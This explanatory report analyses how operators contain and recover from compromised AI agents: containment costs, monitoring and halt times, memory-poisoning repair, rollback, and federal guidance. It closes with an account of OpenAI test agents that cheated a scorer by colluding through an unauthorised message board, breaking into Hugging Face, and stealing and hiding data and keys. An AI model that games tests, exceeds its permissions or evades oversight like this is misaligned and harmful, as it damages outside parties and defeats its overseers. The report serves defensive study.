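An operator can respond to a compromised agent in ways that range from checking its logs more closely to halting every agent that runs on the same model. Broader actions generally block more of what the attacker can do but also tend to take down more of the service. The table compares eight actions for the larger retailer's agent, whose answers about orders are worth $6,000 an hour and whose refunds are worth $4,000 an hour. The losses are for a case in which staff cannot take over any of the agent's work.

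| Action | What it stops | What keeps running | Service lost | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the agent | Nothing | Everything, including the attack | None | None, if the agent cannot edit its logs |
| Re-prompt it | Planted instructions, if the model obeys the new ones | Tools, memory and credentials | Almost none | The agent's behaviour before the change |
| Reset its context | Instructions in the current session | Poisoned memory, tools and credentials | Conversations in progress | The text of the session |
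| Block the payment tool | Refunds through that tool | Order answers and other tools | $4,000 an hour | Very little |
| Revoke its credentials | Anyone's use of those keys | The model, and tools that need no key | $4,000 to $10,000 an hour | Account records, if staff delete the account |
| Make shared storage read-only | New poisoned notes and damage to files | Reading, including of old poisoned notes | Any work that has to save something | New log entries, if the logs share that storage |
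| Isolate the agent | Everything it does through its connections | Other agents it has already influenced | $10,000 an hour | Working memory, if the machine shuts down |
| Halt every deployment of the model | All agents on that model | Stolen keys and agents on other models | Every service that uses the model | The unsaved state of every agent |

### Audits, new instructions and resets

In an audit, staff or a monitoring program check what the agent has read, saved and done. The total cost is the cost of checking plus any damage the attacker does during the audit.

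Continuous auditing can take a lot of compute. At OpenAI, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI puts the compute overhead of this monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

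Re-prompting means giving the agent a new instruction, for example that a ticket can never authorise a refund. The agent keeps working, but the planted text stays in its context, and the model may follow that text instead of the new instruction. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, 37% of attacks succeeded despite a specific warning. At that rate, if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 99%. The agents in those experiments received the warning before the attack, and an agent that is already following planted instructions may be harder to correct.

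A reset ends the session and starts a new one with a clean prompt, but it does not remove poisoned memory. If the retailer's agent has 25 conversations open and the reset takes two minutes, the lost service is worth about $333, and 25 customers have to explain their problem again.

Resetting can also erase the best evidence of how the attack worked. The harness may not keep copies of the prompts it assembles, and if the planted sentence came from a web page that has since changed, the old session may hold the only copy. Saving the session before the reset takes little time and also lets engineers test whether the same text would compromise the replacement agent.

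### Tools, credentials and storage

Blocking the payment tool tends to produce evidence, because the agent may keep trying to issue refunds and the failed calls show which accounts the attacker wanted to pay.

The block has to cover every route to the payment service, because an agent that can run its own commands may be able to contact the service without the blocked tool. A control outside the agent, such as a network gateway that only allows connections to approved destinations, is safer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends a monitored gateway for any network access an agent needs, with a strict list of approved destinations where possible.

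Revoking credentials works even if the attacker has copied them to another machine. The cost depends on how many services each credential covers. If the retailer has separate keys for the payment service and the order database, it can revoke only the payment key and lose $4,000 an hour, rather than the $10,000 it would lose if one key covered both. Temporary access passes may stay valid until they expire, so the operator has to cancel those as well. Disabling an account instead of deleting it helps preserve its history for investigators.

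Revocation also leaves the agent's goals unchanged, as OpenAI found when its agents rebuilt their message board.

Making shared storage read-only stops a compromised agent from planting new notes for other agents, and from deleting or encrypting files. Other agents can still read notes that it poisoned earlier, so the operator also has to find and block those. If 10% of order questions require the agent to save something, such as a new delivery address, the retailer loses about $600 an hour. Read-only storage also preserves the files, which helps investigators, but logs kept there will stop recording, so the retailer should move the logs first.

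### Isolation and a full halt

Isolating the agent cuts all its connections, so both the retailer's services stop. Engineers can leave the isolated machine running. Switching it off would erase its working memory, which may contain the current prompt and temporary credentials. Isolation doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as scheduling a payment or writing a handover note that another agent has saved.

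The agencies' guidance also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after one job. This makes a compromised agent quick to replace, but discarding the machine also destroys the evidence on it unless the operator has already copied the logs elsewhere.

The broadest action is to halt every deployment of the model. This makes sense if someone has tampered with the model itself, or if the operator cannot tell which agents are compromised. Suppose the retailer also uses the model for stock planning and product translations, and these services are worth another $15,000 an hour. A full halt then costs $25,000 an hour, compared with $10,000 for isolating the support agent. A company that rents its model can halt only its own agents, while the model's provider can halt every customer's agents, including those that are not compromised.

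An operator with poor information may choose this option when a narrower one would do. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that operators who fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident could suspend more of the system than necessary. In the retailer's case, an audit that cleared the stock and translation agents would save $15,000 an hour, far more than the audit is likely to cost.

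### The Agentic Network Security Game

The best action also depends on how the attacker will respond. If the retailer always resets its agent after an alarm, an attacker has a reason to plant instructions in memory, where a reset won't remove them. The Agentic Network Security Game, which Lanier and colleagues presented in September 2026, simulates this kind of contest between an attacker and a defender.

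The new game extends CyGym, an earlier game about a computer network. In CyGym, the attacker either has access to a machine or does not, and the defender sees only part of the network. The new game replaces the machines with language-model agents, and the attacker subverts an agent's goals by planting instructions in content it reads or by triggering a malicious tool. A subverted agent can pass the instructions to other agents. It may also finish its legitimate task, so a completed task does not show that the agent is uncompromised.

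The defender can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate an agent, but has only noisy signals about which agents are subverted. The attacker cannot see resets and has to probe the agents to find out which ones it still controls.

Noisy signals limit what the defender can conclude from an audit. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being subverted, and the audit flags 80% of subverted agents and 10% of healthy ones. A flag raises the chance of subversion to 67%, so one in three flagged agents is healthy, and isolating it would interrupt service needlessly. If the audit doesn't flag the agent, the chance falls to about 5%.

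The attacker and the defender also have separate payoffs, so one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. Isolating its agent costs the retailer $10,000 an hour, but the attacker does not receive that money. In the made-up game below, each side has two choices. The attacker spends $1,000 in effort to poison the agent's memory and keeps only part of what the retailer loses.

| | Attacker relies on the current session | Attacker poisons memory |
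|---|---|---|
| Retailer resets the agent | Retailer loses $300, attacker gains nothing | Retailer loses $20,300, attacker gains $4,000 |
| Retailer isolates the agent | Retailer loses $10,000, attacker gains nothing | Retailer loses $10,000, attacker loses $1,000 |

The attacker gains by poisoning the agent's memory if the retailer always resets, but wastes effort if the retailer always isolates. Once attackers stop poisoning the memory, though, a reset would be enough. At the game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, the retailer isolates the agent 80% of the time and the attacker poisons the memory 48.5% of the time. Isolation costs the retailer less than a reset whenever the retailer puts the chance of poisoned memory above 48.5%.

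The simulated game has far too many strategies for a table like this. Lanier and colleagues start with a few strategies for each side and simulate every pair to estimate the payoffs. They then calculate an equilibrium, train a new strategy for each side that does well against the other side's current mix of strategies, and repeat. The simulations take the most time because each pair of strategies needs several runs.

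The researchers' method runs only the simulations most likely to change the equilibrium, and predicts the other payoffs. They measured the results by exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching strategy:

exploitability = max(defender's best gain from switching, attacker's best gain from switching)

In the test on the agent game, each side had seven strategies, making 49 pairs, and the researchers had already simulated 36 of them. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of the remaining 13 pairs, while a version that chose pairs at random needed four.

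This result is about computing equilibria efficiently. Lanier and colleagues do not report when isolating an agent is better than resetting it, so an operator cannot take a containment rule from the experiments. An operator could use the game's structure to work out a rule, but would need its own estimates of service losses, audit errors and attackers' gains.

### What the US agencies recommend

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the voluntary key practices in October 2026. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence (SI) agents". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing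 for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments where developers test models.

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These three bear most directly on the order of containment and recovery:

- Practice 5, under "respond": collect, retain and analyse evidence.
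- Practice 6, under "respond": mitigate and shut down undesired activity.
- Practice 7, under "recover": verify and strengthen containment before resuming the agent's activity.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presents practices 5 and 6 as a sequence, evidence first and shutdown second. Following that order literally would let the retailer's agent keep paying bad refunds while investigators copied its logs. The agencies probably don't intend such a strict order, because they want organisations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident and to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly once they detect a problem. An operator can avoid most of the conflict by copying logs to separate storage all the time, so that an immediate shutdown destroys little evidence.

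Under practice 7, the operator checks and strengthens containment before the agent resumes work. The recommended response in the cost-impact model by Soikkeli and colleagues is sometimes to leave the attacker's next target exposed while engineers restore the service. An operator who follows practice 7 could not put an agent back to work with that target still exposed, however expensive the outage.

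None of the ten practices involves weighing the cost of lost service. The agencies say that some practices may depend on an incident's severity, but the factors they name are the agent's actions and the effect on internal or external systems. They ask each organisation to set its own severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. They also recommend a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and enforces them automatically. An operator could compare costs when writing that policy and decide, for example, to block the payment tool after a suspicious refund and to isolate the agent after a suspicious change to memory.

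An earlier guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, comes closer to ranking costs against safety. According to TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, it advises organisations to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. That advice supports accepting some lost service to contain an agent, but it does not help an operator decide how much.

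The October practices also exclude the retailer's main problem. They cover a "control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so an incident does not qualify if its primary cause is planted text or a deliberately tampered model. Unauthorised payments could qualify if the agent made them on its own initiative, but not if it made them because of a planted ticket.

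To handle the planted ticket, the retailer has to rely on ordinary incident guidance, such as the NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating that guide as future work.

### OpenAI's pauses and halt times

OpenAI has contained its agents on a much larger scale. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Help Net Security adds that a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

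A second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI (2026) stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training has since resumed without live internet access.

These pauses delay research and may leave the company paying for idle computers. The service loss in the cost-impact model would leave out most of this loss, because pausing the training of a future model takes no current service away from customers.

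Monitoring may take up more computing over time than an occasional long pause. If it adds 20% to the computing needed for a workload, a year of monitoring uses as much computing as 73 days of the work. The September pause lasted 11 days, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same workloads. But monitoring can shorten an attack, while a pause that begins after the damage cannot. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web.

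In November, OpenAI described a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Most of the delay in stopping a model's output comes before that order. Under the procedures that Fortune described in August, monitoring tools should alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

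| Stage | Time limit | Tool calls at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools send an alert | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Teams check for a false alarm | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Central system stops the model's output | 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |

If all three limits apply to the same incident, the halt takes about 1% of the total time, so making it faster would save little. An automatic halt at the moment of the alert would prevent up to half an hour of further damage, but it would also stop healthy jobs after false alarms. The total excludes any time before the monitoring tools detect a problem. Stopping the model's output also may not cancel a command that a tool is already running.

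These times are hard to fit into the network model, where the simulated attacker takes at most one step per period. If every tool call by the retailer's agent could be an attack step, a period could last no more than ten seconds. At ten seconds per period, the 35-second halt would take 3.5 periods, the hour before it would take 360, and an 11-day pause would take about 95,000.

Soikkeli and colleagues tested delays of up to four attack steps. Whether an hour's delay exceeds that depends on how many calls advance the attack. If one in a hundred does, the attacker gains 3.6 steps in an hour on average, which is within the tested range. If one in ten does, the attacker gains 36, and the simulations offer little guidance on whether leaving the agent running would save money.

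## What can be restored after an agent has acted

In the cost-impact model by Soikkeli and colleagues, recovery replaces a component with a clean copy at a fixed time and cost. To recover from a compromised agent, the retailer has to install a clean copy, remove the false approval from everything the agent has stored, and deal with the refunds and emails that have already gone out. The retailer can do the first two on systems it controls, but the third often needs help from someone else, such as a bank, and parts of it may be impossible.

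The three jobs can have different deadlines, which a model with a single recovery time cannot represent. Suppose the retailer's payment company can cancel a refund for two hours after the agent issues it. The agent pays out $500 an hour in bad refunds and keeps running for six hours after the clerk raises the alarm, while engineers prepare its replacement. If staff start cancelling refunds as soon as the alarm is raised, they can recover the $1,000 paid out in the previous two hours and the $3,000 paid out in the next six. If they wait until the new agent is ready, they can recover only the $1,000 from the last two hours.

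### Rebuilding the agent and its stored state

Because a compromise can sit outside the model, Matsuoka advises investigators to save the logs and record a hash of each part of the agent. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Engineers then rebuild each part from a source that the agent could not have altered:

| What to rebuild | How to restore it |
|---|---|
| Model files, including add-ons and the software that runs them | Reinstall known-good versions and check their hashes |
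| Startup prompts and templates | Reinstall from a protected list of approved versions |
| Skills, plugins and tool descriptions | Reinstall from the same kind of list |
| Tasks that run automatically at startup | List and check each one |
| Memory, summaries and search indexes | Rebuild from records that show where each item came from |
| Credentials | Replace them |
| Rules on what the agent may do | Verify them before the agent resumes work |

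Engineers run canary tests, harmless trials meant to reveal a surviving compromise, before restoring the agent's network and messaging access in stages. The retailer could connect the new agent to a dummy payment account and send it a ticket quoting the attacker's code. If the agent pays, the false approval still exists somewhere.

Matsuoka also recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, and not giving ordinary agents the credentials that control backups. Otherwise an attacker could use a compromised agent to destroy the copies needed to repair it.

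A protected backup can still contain the compromise. Survivor, the Linux recovery system by Chevalier and colleagues, treats the last saved state before the first related alert as safe. The retailer's first alert came two days after the agent saved the false approval, so that state would include the approval. A backup from before the planted ticket would be clean, but it would lack two days of legitimate notes. Rebuilding memory item by item could remove the false approval and keep those notes, if the retailer can tell which items came from the ticket.

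### Removing a bad memory

Deleting one note may leave copies of its contents elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists places where a deleted fact can survive, including summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills. The survey describes a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source and restores only what passes a check. This method requires a record of where each item came from, which an agent destroys when it condenses many notes into a summary without keeping their sources.

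*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how much such a record helps. Six models each worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant and read documents containing 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. Motwani then withdrew every document containing a planted item. Depending on the model, 67–93% of the planted items the agent had saved were still in memory when its notes did not record their sources. None remained when the software labelled each note with its source.

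The test did not measure how many legitimate memories the repair removed. Each label covered a whole session, so the repair would remove a genuine note along with a planted one from the same session. Motwani cites results from another benchmark, MemSecBench, in which memory repair often removed harmless entries too.

Labels can also prevent damage before anyone starts a repair. Motwani compared an agent without labels, one whose model could see them, and one whose software also stopped untrusted notes from triggering payments or other consequential actions:

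| Model | Planted items saved | Caused a wrong action, no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

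Enforcement interrupts users even when nobody attacks. The models completed 89–100% of requests correctly without involving the user when enforcement was off, but every model completed 86% when it was on. This is because the 105 requests included 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and the agent needed one confirmation or question before it could act on each. An operator therefore has to accept these interruptions all the time, although source labels help with repair only after a compromise.

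Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as revoked but still return it to the agent. Shen and colleagues measured how often agents act on such entries, using five memory systems, nine models and nine scenarios. Each memory held a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it. When they wrote both policies directly into memory, two systems returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the current one in every scenario. One did so by default, and the other did so only after they changed a setting.

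On those two systems, agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials. The researchers then tried several defences:

| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the action the model has chosen | 18.1% |
| Withhold revoked entries from the model | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the text indicated which policy was outdated. In one scenario, the revoked policy required agents to delete all backups after a suspected breach. Agents chose to delete them in 46% of trials, even though their prompt prohibited this without written approval.

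A system can withhold revoked entries only if it has marked them as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, one system recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios, another in six, and the other three in none. If the retailer merely tells its agent that the approval was false, the agent may save the correction as a second note and keep the first. A canary test is better evidence that the repair worked than a "revoked" mark in the database.

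### Rollback, compensation and provenance

Three methods can help repair the effects of the agent's past actions. Rollback returns stored data to an earlier state. Compensation means taking a new action to offset an old one. Provenance tracking records which inputs influenced which actions, so responders know what to reverse.

Operating-system researchers developed rollback for intrusions long before language-model agents existed. Chevalier and colleagues describe earlier systems that log every event on a machine, then either undo the illegitimate operations or replay the legitimate ones from a clean state. These systems preserve most legitimate work but can produce gigabytes of logs a day. Their own system, Survivor, records only which files a service has changed and restores those files and the service's running processes.

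All these systems restore data on the machine itself. The retailer can restore its order database this way, but doing so does not restore the records at the customer's bank to an earlier state.

Compensation for such cases comes from databases and distributed systems, where engineers use a pattern called a saga to divide a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Its software logs the agent's actions outside the model's reasoning and uses the log to reverse them, starting with the latest.

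For the retailer, the log and its reversal might look like this:

| Order of reversal | What the agent did | Offsetting action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emailed the customer to confirm the refund | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| 2 | Paid the refund | Cancel it or ask for the money back | The fraudster has moved the money |
| 3 | Marked the order as refunded | Restore the old entry | Nothing, if no other system has used it |

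*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system called Planarian, which takes snapshots of local data and records an action to offset each remote change. Planarian works only if those actions exist and succeed.

Compensation also requires the retailer to know which refunds were bad. Provenance tracking can help by linking each refund to the ticket or memory that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports an action from information that merely influenced it. The false approval caused the refund without justifying it, so a record of supporting evidence alone could miss the connection, and responders need a record of influence too. The survey also found few systems whose records would reveal tampering, which is a problem if the compromised agent can edit its own records.

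### When a rollback repeats the payment

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can add to the loss. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, who secretly controls one of the services the agent uses. After the payment goes through, Bob makes the agent crash. The harness restores it from a checkpoint saved before the payment, so the agent sends the money again.

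Banks usually catch a repeated request by its reference number. Ordinary software would send the same number twice, but the restored model writes a new one, so the bank treats the request as a separate payment and Bob ends up with $1,000. The same work lists reports of problems with tools' side effects across 12 agent frameworks, including tools that run twice after a restart. Google's documentation for its agent development kit warns that rewinding an agent cannot undo effects outside it.

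Recording irreversible actions outside the checkpoint can prevent a second payment. After a restart, the software gives the agent the recorded result instead of sending the request again. If the connection failed before the bank replied, the software should check with the bank whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this reconciliation and contrasts it with a blind retry, which can create a duplicate payment.

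*Can You Undo It?* (2026) adds that restoring a local file does not show that a disclosure has been undone. If the retailer's agent emails customer records to an attacker, the attacker will still have them even after the retailer fully restores its own files.

### AIR: an agent that repairs its own damage

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, report the most detailed test of repairs by agents. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response. It uses short rules in ordinary language, each with three parts:

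- The trigger names the tool whose use activates the rule.
- The check describes a harmful result, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder.
- The remedy tells the agent how to contain and repair the harm, for example by deleting the copy and looking for others.

After each use of a matching tool, the agent inspects its environment and decides whether the check describes what has happened. If so, it carries out the remedy and ends the original task. It then writes a second kind of rule, which blocks similar plans before the agent uses a tool to carry them out.

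Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. A code agent wrote and ran programs, an embodied agent handled objects in a simulated home, and a computer-use agent worked in a web browser. In one example, the embodied agent poured coffee on a television that was on, then turned it off and cleaned up the spill. In another, the computer-use agent opened a phishing email, then closed and deleted it.

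Adding up the researchers' results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average check | Average repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 scored | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Embodied | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Computer-use | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

Writing each new blocking rule took another 36 to 94 seconds on average. The rules worked well on similar tasks. When the code agent repeated 100 risky tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third.

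AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the computer-use agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer, so an operator would have slower service even without an incident.

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 7 of its 25 risk categories. Xiao and colleagues did not score the other 18 because they considered the incidents in them irreversible. Those 18 categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents, or 78%.

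That figure is a poor estimate of how often agents cause permanent harm. At least ten of the 18 categories cover flaws in code the agent wrote, such as a badly chosen random seed or a missing default case. A programmer can usually correct these before anyone relies on the code. The 33 incidents in which an agent posted sensitive files online or deleted them are much clearer cases of irreversible harm.

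Prepared instructions made repairs more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues removed them in a separate comparison and left the agents to work out their own, the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% for the embodied agent and from 98% to 77% for the computer-use agent. The 98% figure covers only incidents that AIR had detected. Repairs also took about 30% longer without the instructions.

Someone still has to write remedies that can work. Some of the rules GPT-5 wrote required the agent to restore a deleted file, which it could not do.

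These results apply only partly to a compromised agent. The tests gave agents risky instructions, but no attacker took over an agent doing legitimate work. AIR also relies on the same agent to detect the harm and repair it. If the retailer's rule checks for refunds above the limit that no manager has approved, an agent that believes the false approval would conclude that nothing was wrong. Even if it noticed a problem, an attacker might have instructed it to hide the evidence or send another payment as the "repair".

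A clean agent or ordinary software could do the checking and repairs instead, using logs that the compromised agent cannot change. For example, the retailer's payment software could compare each refund with the company's own list of approvals. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second system, but an agent that an attacker has deceived may be confident in a wrong answer and so not pass the case on.

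### How often anyone has tested recovery

Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed in June 2026, compared with 269 that covered retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what it cost. The share of works that included rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

The count of 27 is approximate. Two people classified a sample of the works, and they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them marked as covering rollback. The count also combines three capabilities: restoring an agent's internal data, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent. Ding and colleagues believe the last is even rarer.

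Products show a similar gap. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 38 harnesses and runtimes in practical use and 12 research systems. Of the 38 in practical use, 37 offered human approval and 37 offered sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach. None offered saga-style compensation for an agent's completed actions, though two could undo their own internal changes when a later step failed. Three of the research systems had evaluated compensation for outside effects.

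*UndoBench* (2026) measures recovery more directly. It tests whether an agent can recover when an outside system fails partway through a task, and measures this separately from whether the agent can finish the task. It has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, including some in which an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. These are technical faults rather than attacks, but if the retailer cut off its agent in the middle of a payment, it might also not know whether the payment went through.

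Operators currently have little basis for entering a standard recovery time or success rate into a cost model. AIR's repairs took seconds in test environments, where the agents already had the tools they needed. Those results provide little evidence of how long a bank takes to return a payment or how often it refuses.

### A small share of actions can cause most of the loss

Most actions by AI agents seem to be reversible. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences. One example was sending messages to people outside the organisation.

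A share of actions can be very different from a share of losses. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmful actions, of which 1% are irreversible. Each reversible action costs $2 to undo, and each irreversible one causes $1,000 of damage:

| Type of action | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 9,900 | $2 | $19,800 |
| Irreversible | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The irreversible 1% causes 83% of the loss. More generally, if p is the irreversible share of harmful actions, irreversible actions cause more than half of the total loss when:

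cost of an irreversible action / cost of undoing a reversible one > (1 − p) / p

At 1%, an irreversible action has to cost more than 99 times as much as undoing a reversible one, but at 20% the threshold falls to four times.

The share of actions that cannot be reversed can easily rise after a compromise. Anthropic measured agents in general use, but an attacker chooses actions for personal gain. Someone who controls the retailer's agent has more reason to send out money or customer records than to correct delivery addresses. The attacker may also prefer actions that the retailer cannot reverse.

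Precautions are less burdensome because few actions in ordinary use are irreversible. If the retailer's agent takes 400 actions an hour and 1% are irreversible, requiring approval for those actions means about four requests an hour. *Can You Undo It?* proposes a common way for tools to declare how reversible their actions are, which a harness could use to decide when to request approval. It also describes POLAR, an earlier system that searches for a sequence of actions to undo each proposed tool call and rejects calls that are too hard to reverse.

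## Losses that fall outside the compromised hosts

Many actions that an operator cannot reverse, such as paying a fraudster or emailing out customer records, take effect on someone else's system. Outside loss is loss to data, systems or people beyond the hosts, which are the machines and services the compromised agent runs on. Isolation acts on the hosts, so isolating them at once may still stop only part of the loss.

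### Four routes out of the host

An agent may act on another organisation's system with valid credentials. For example, the retailer's agent might book deliveries through a courier's website, using an account the courier gave the retailer. If the agent were compromised, it could cancel hundreds of deliveries, and the courier's system would accept every request as genuine. Isolating the agent would stop further requests, but someone would still have to rebook the cancelled deliveries.

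A compromised agent may also disclose data. Isolating the agent prevents it from sending more, but does not remove the copies that already exist. The harm can keep growing afterwards, for example if the attacker sells customer records to other criminals.

Changes to records that other people rely on can also cause losses after the agent is isolated. Suppose a retailer's agent has altered the addresses on 40 orders, and the courier collects the parcels at three o'clock. If the retailer isolates the agent at noon and does nothing else, all 40 parcels will still go to the wrong addresses. The retailer has three hours to correct the records or phone the courier.

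Finally, an attacker may copy credentials or model files. A copied access key usually works from any machine until it expires or its issuer, which may not be the retailer, revokes it. Nobody can revoke a copied model file, so an attacker who takes the retailer's customised model can run it on their own computers for as long as they like.

| Route | What isolating the host stops | What continues |
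|---|---|---|
| Actions on other systems under valid credentials | New requests from the host | Scheduled jobs, and programs the agent has started elsewhere |
| Disclosure of data | Further copying through the host | Use and resale of existing copies |
| Changes to records others rely on | New changes | Decisions based on the false records |
| Copied credentials or model files | Further copying | All use of the existing copies |

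### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack.

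The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks and wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack in search of clues. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

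According to OpenAI's August report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets at Hugging Face, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrative control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents got started with the help of 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, which they found in a public dataset. They then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to go further. On the servers they took over, they installed a program that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. If OpenAI had isolated its machines at that point, its agents could not have written more commands, but the program would have kept running on Hugging Face's servers.

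Isolation would probably still have prevented much of the later damage, because the models choosing each step ran at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues describe how activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the test runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer also contributed.

Isolation could not have recovered the data the agents took. One downloaded a private 731 MB file of test material. Another took a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete the parts from its site, but not from the computer of anyone who had already downloaded them.

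Altered records caused less trouble. An agent changed code in a private repository and opened a request to merge the change, but none of the changed code reached released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

A stolen key can remain usable after the agents that stole it are gone. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key material in storage and used it to regain administrator access. The same can happen with a stolen key to an outside system.

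### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to stop the tests. The dates below come mainly from its report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes an internal software service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
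| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |

The staff who investigated the June alert found agents misusing the internal service and let the run continue. OpenAI intervened about a week later, after heavy use by the agents had made the service unavailable. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

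The outage that prompted OpenAI to act was a loss of availability on its own systems, the kind of loss that network cost models measure best. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no such loss at OpenAI, which said the incident did not affect its customers' data or the functions and availability of its products. Under a model that counts only lost service to OpenAI's customers, the loss from the attack would therefore have been zero.

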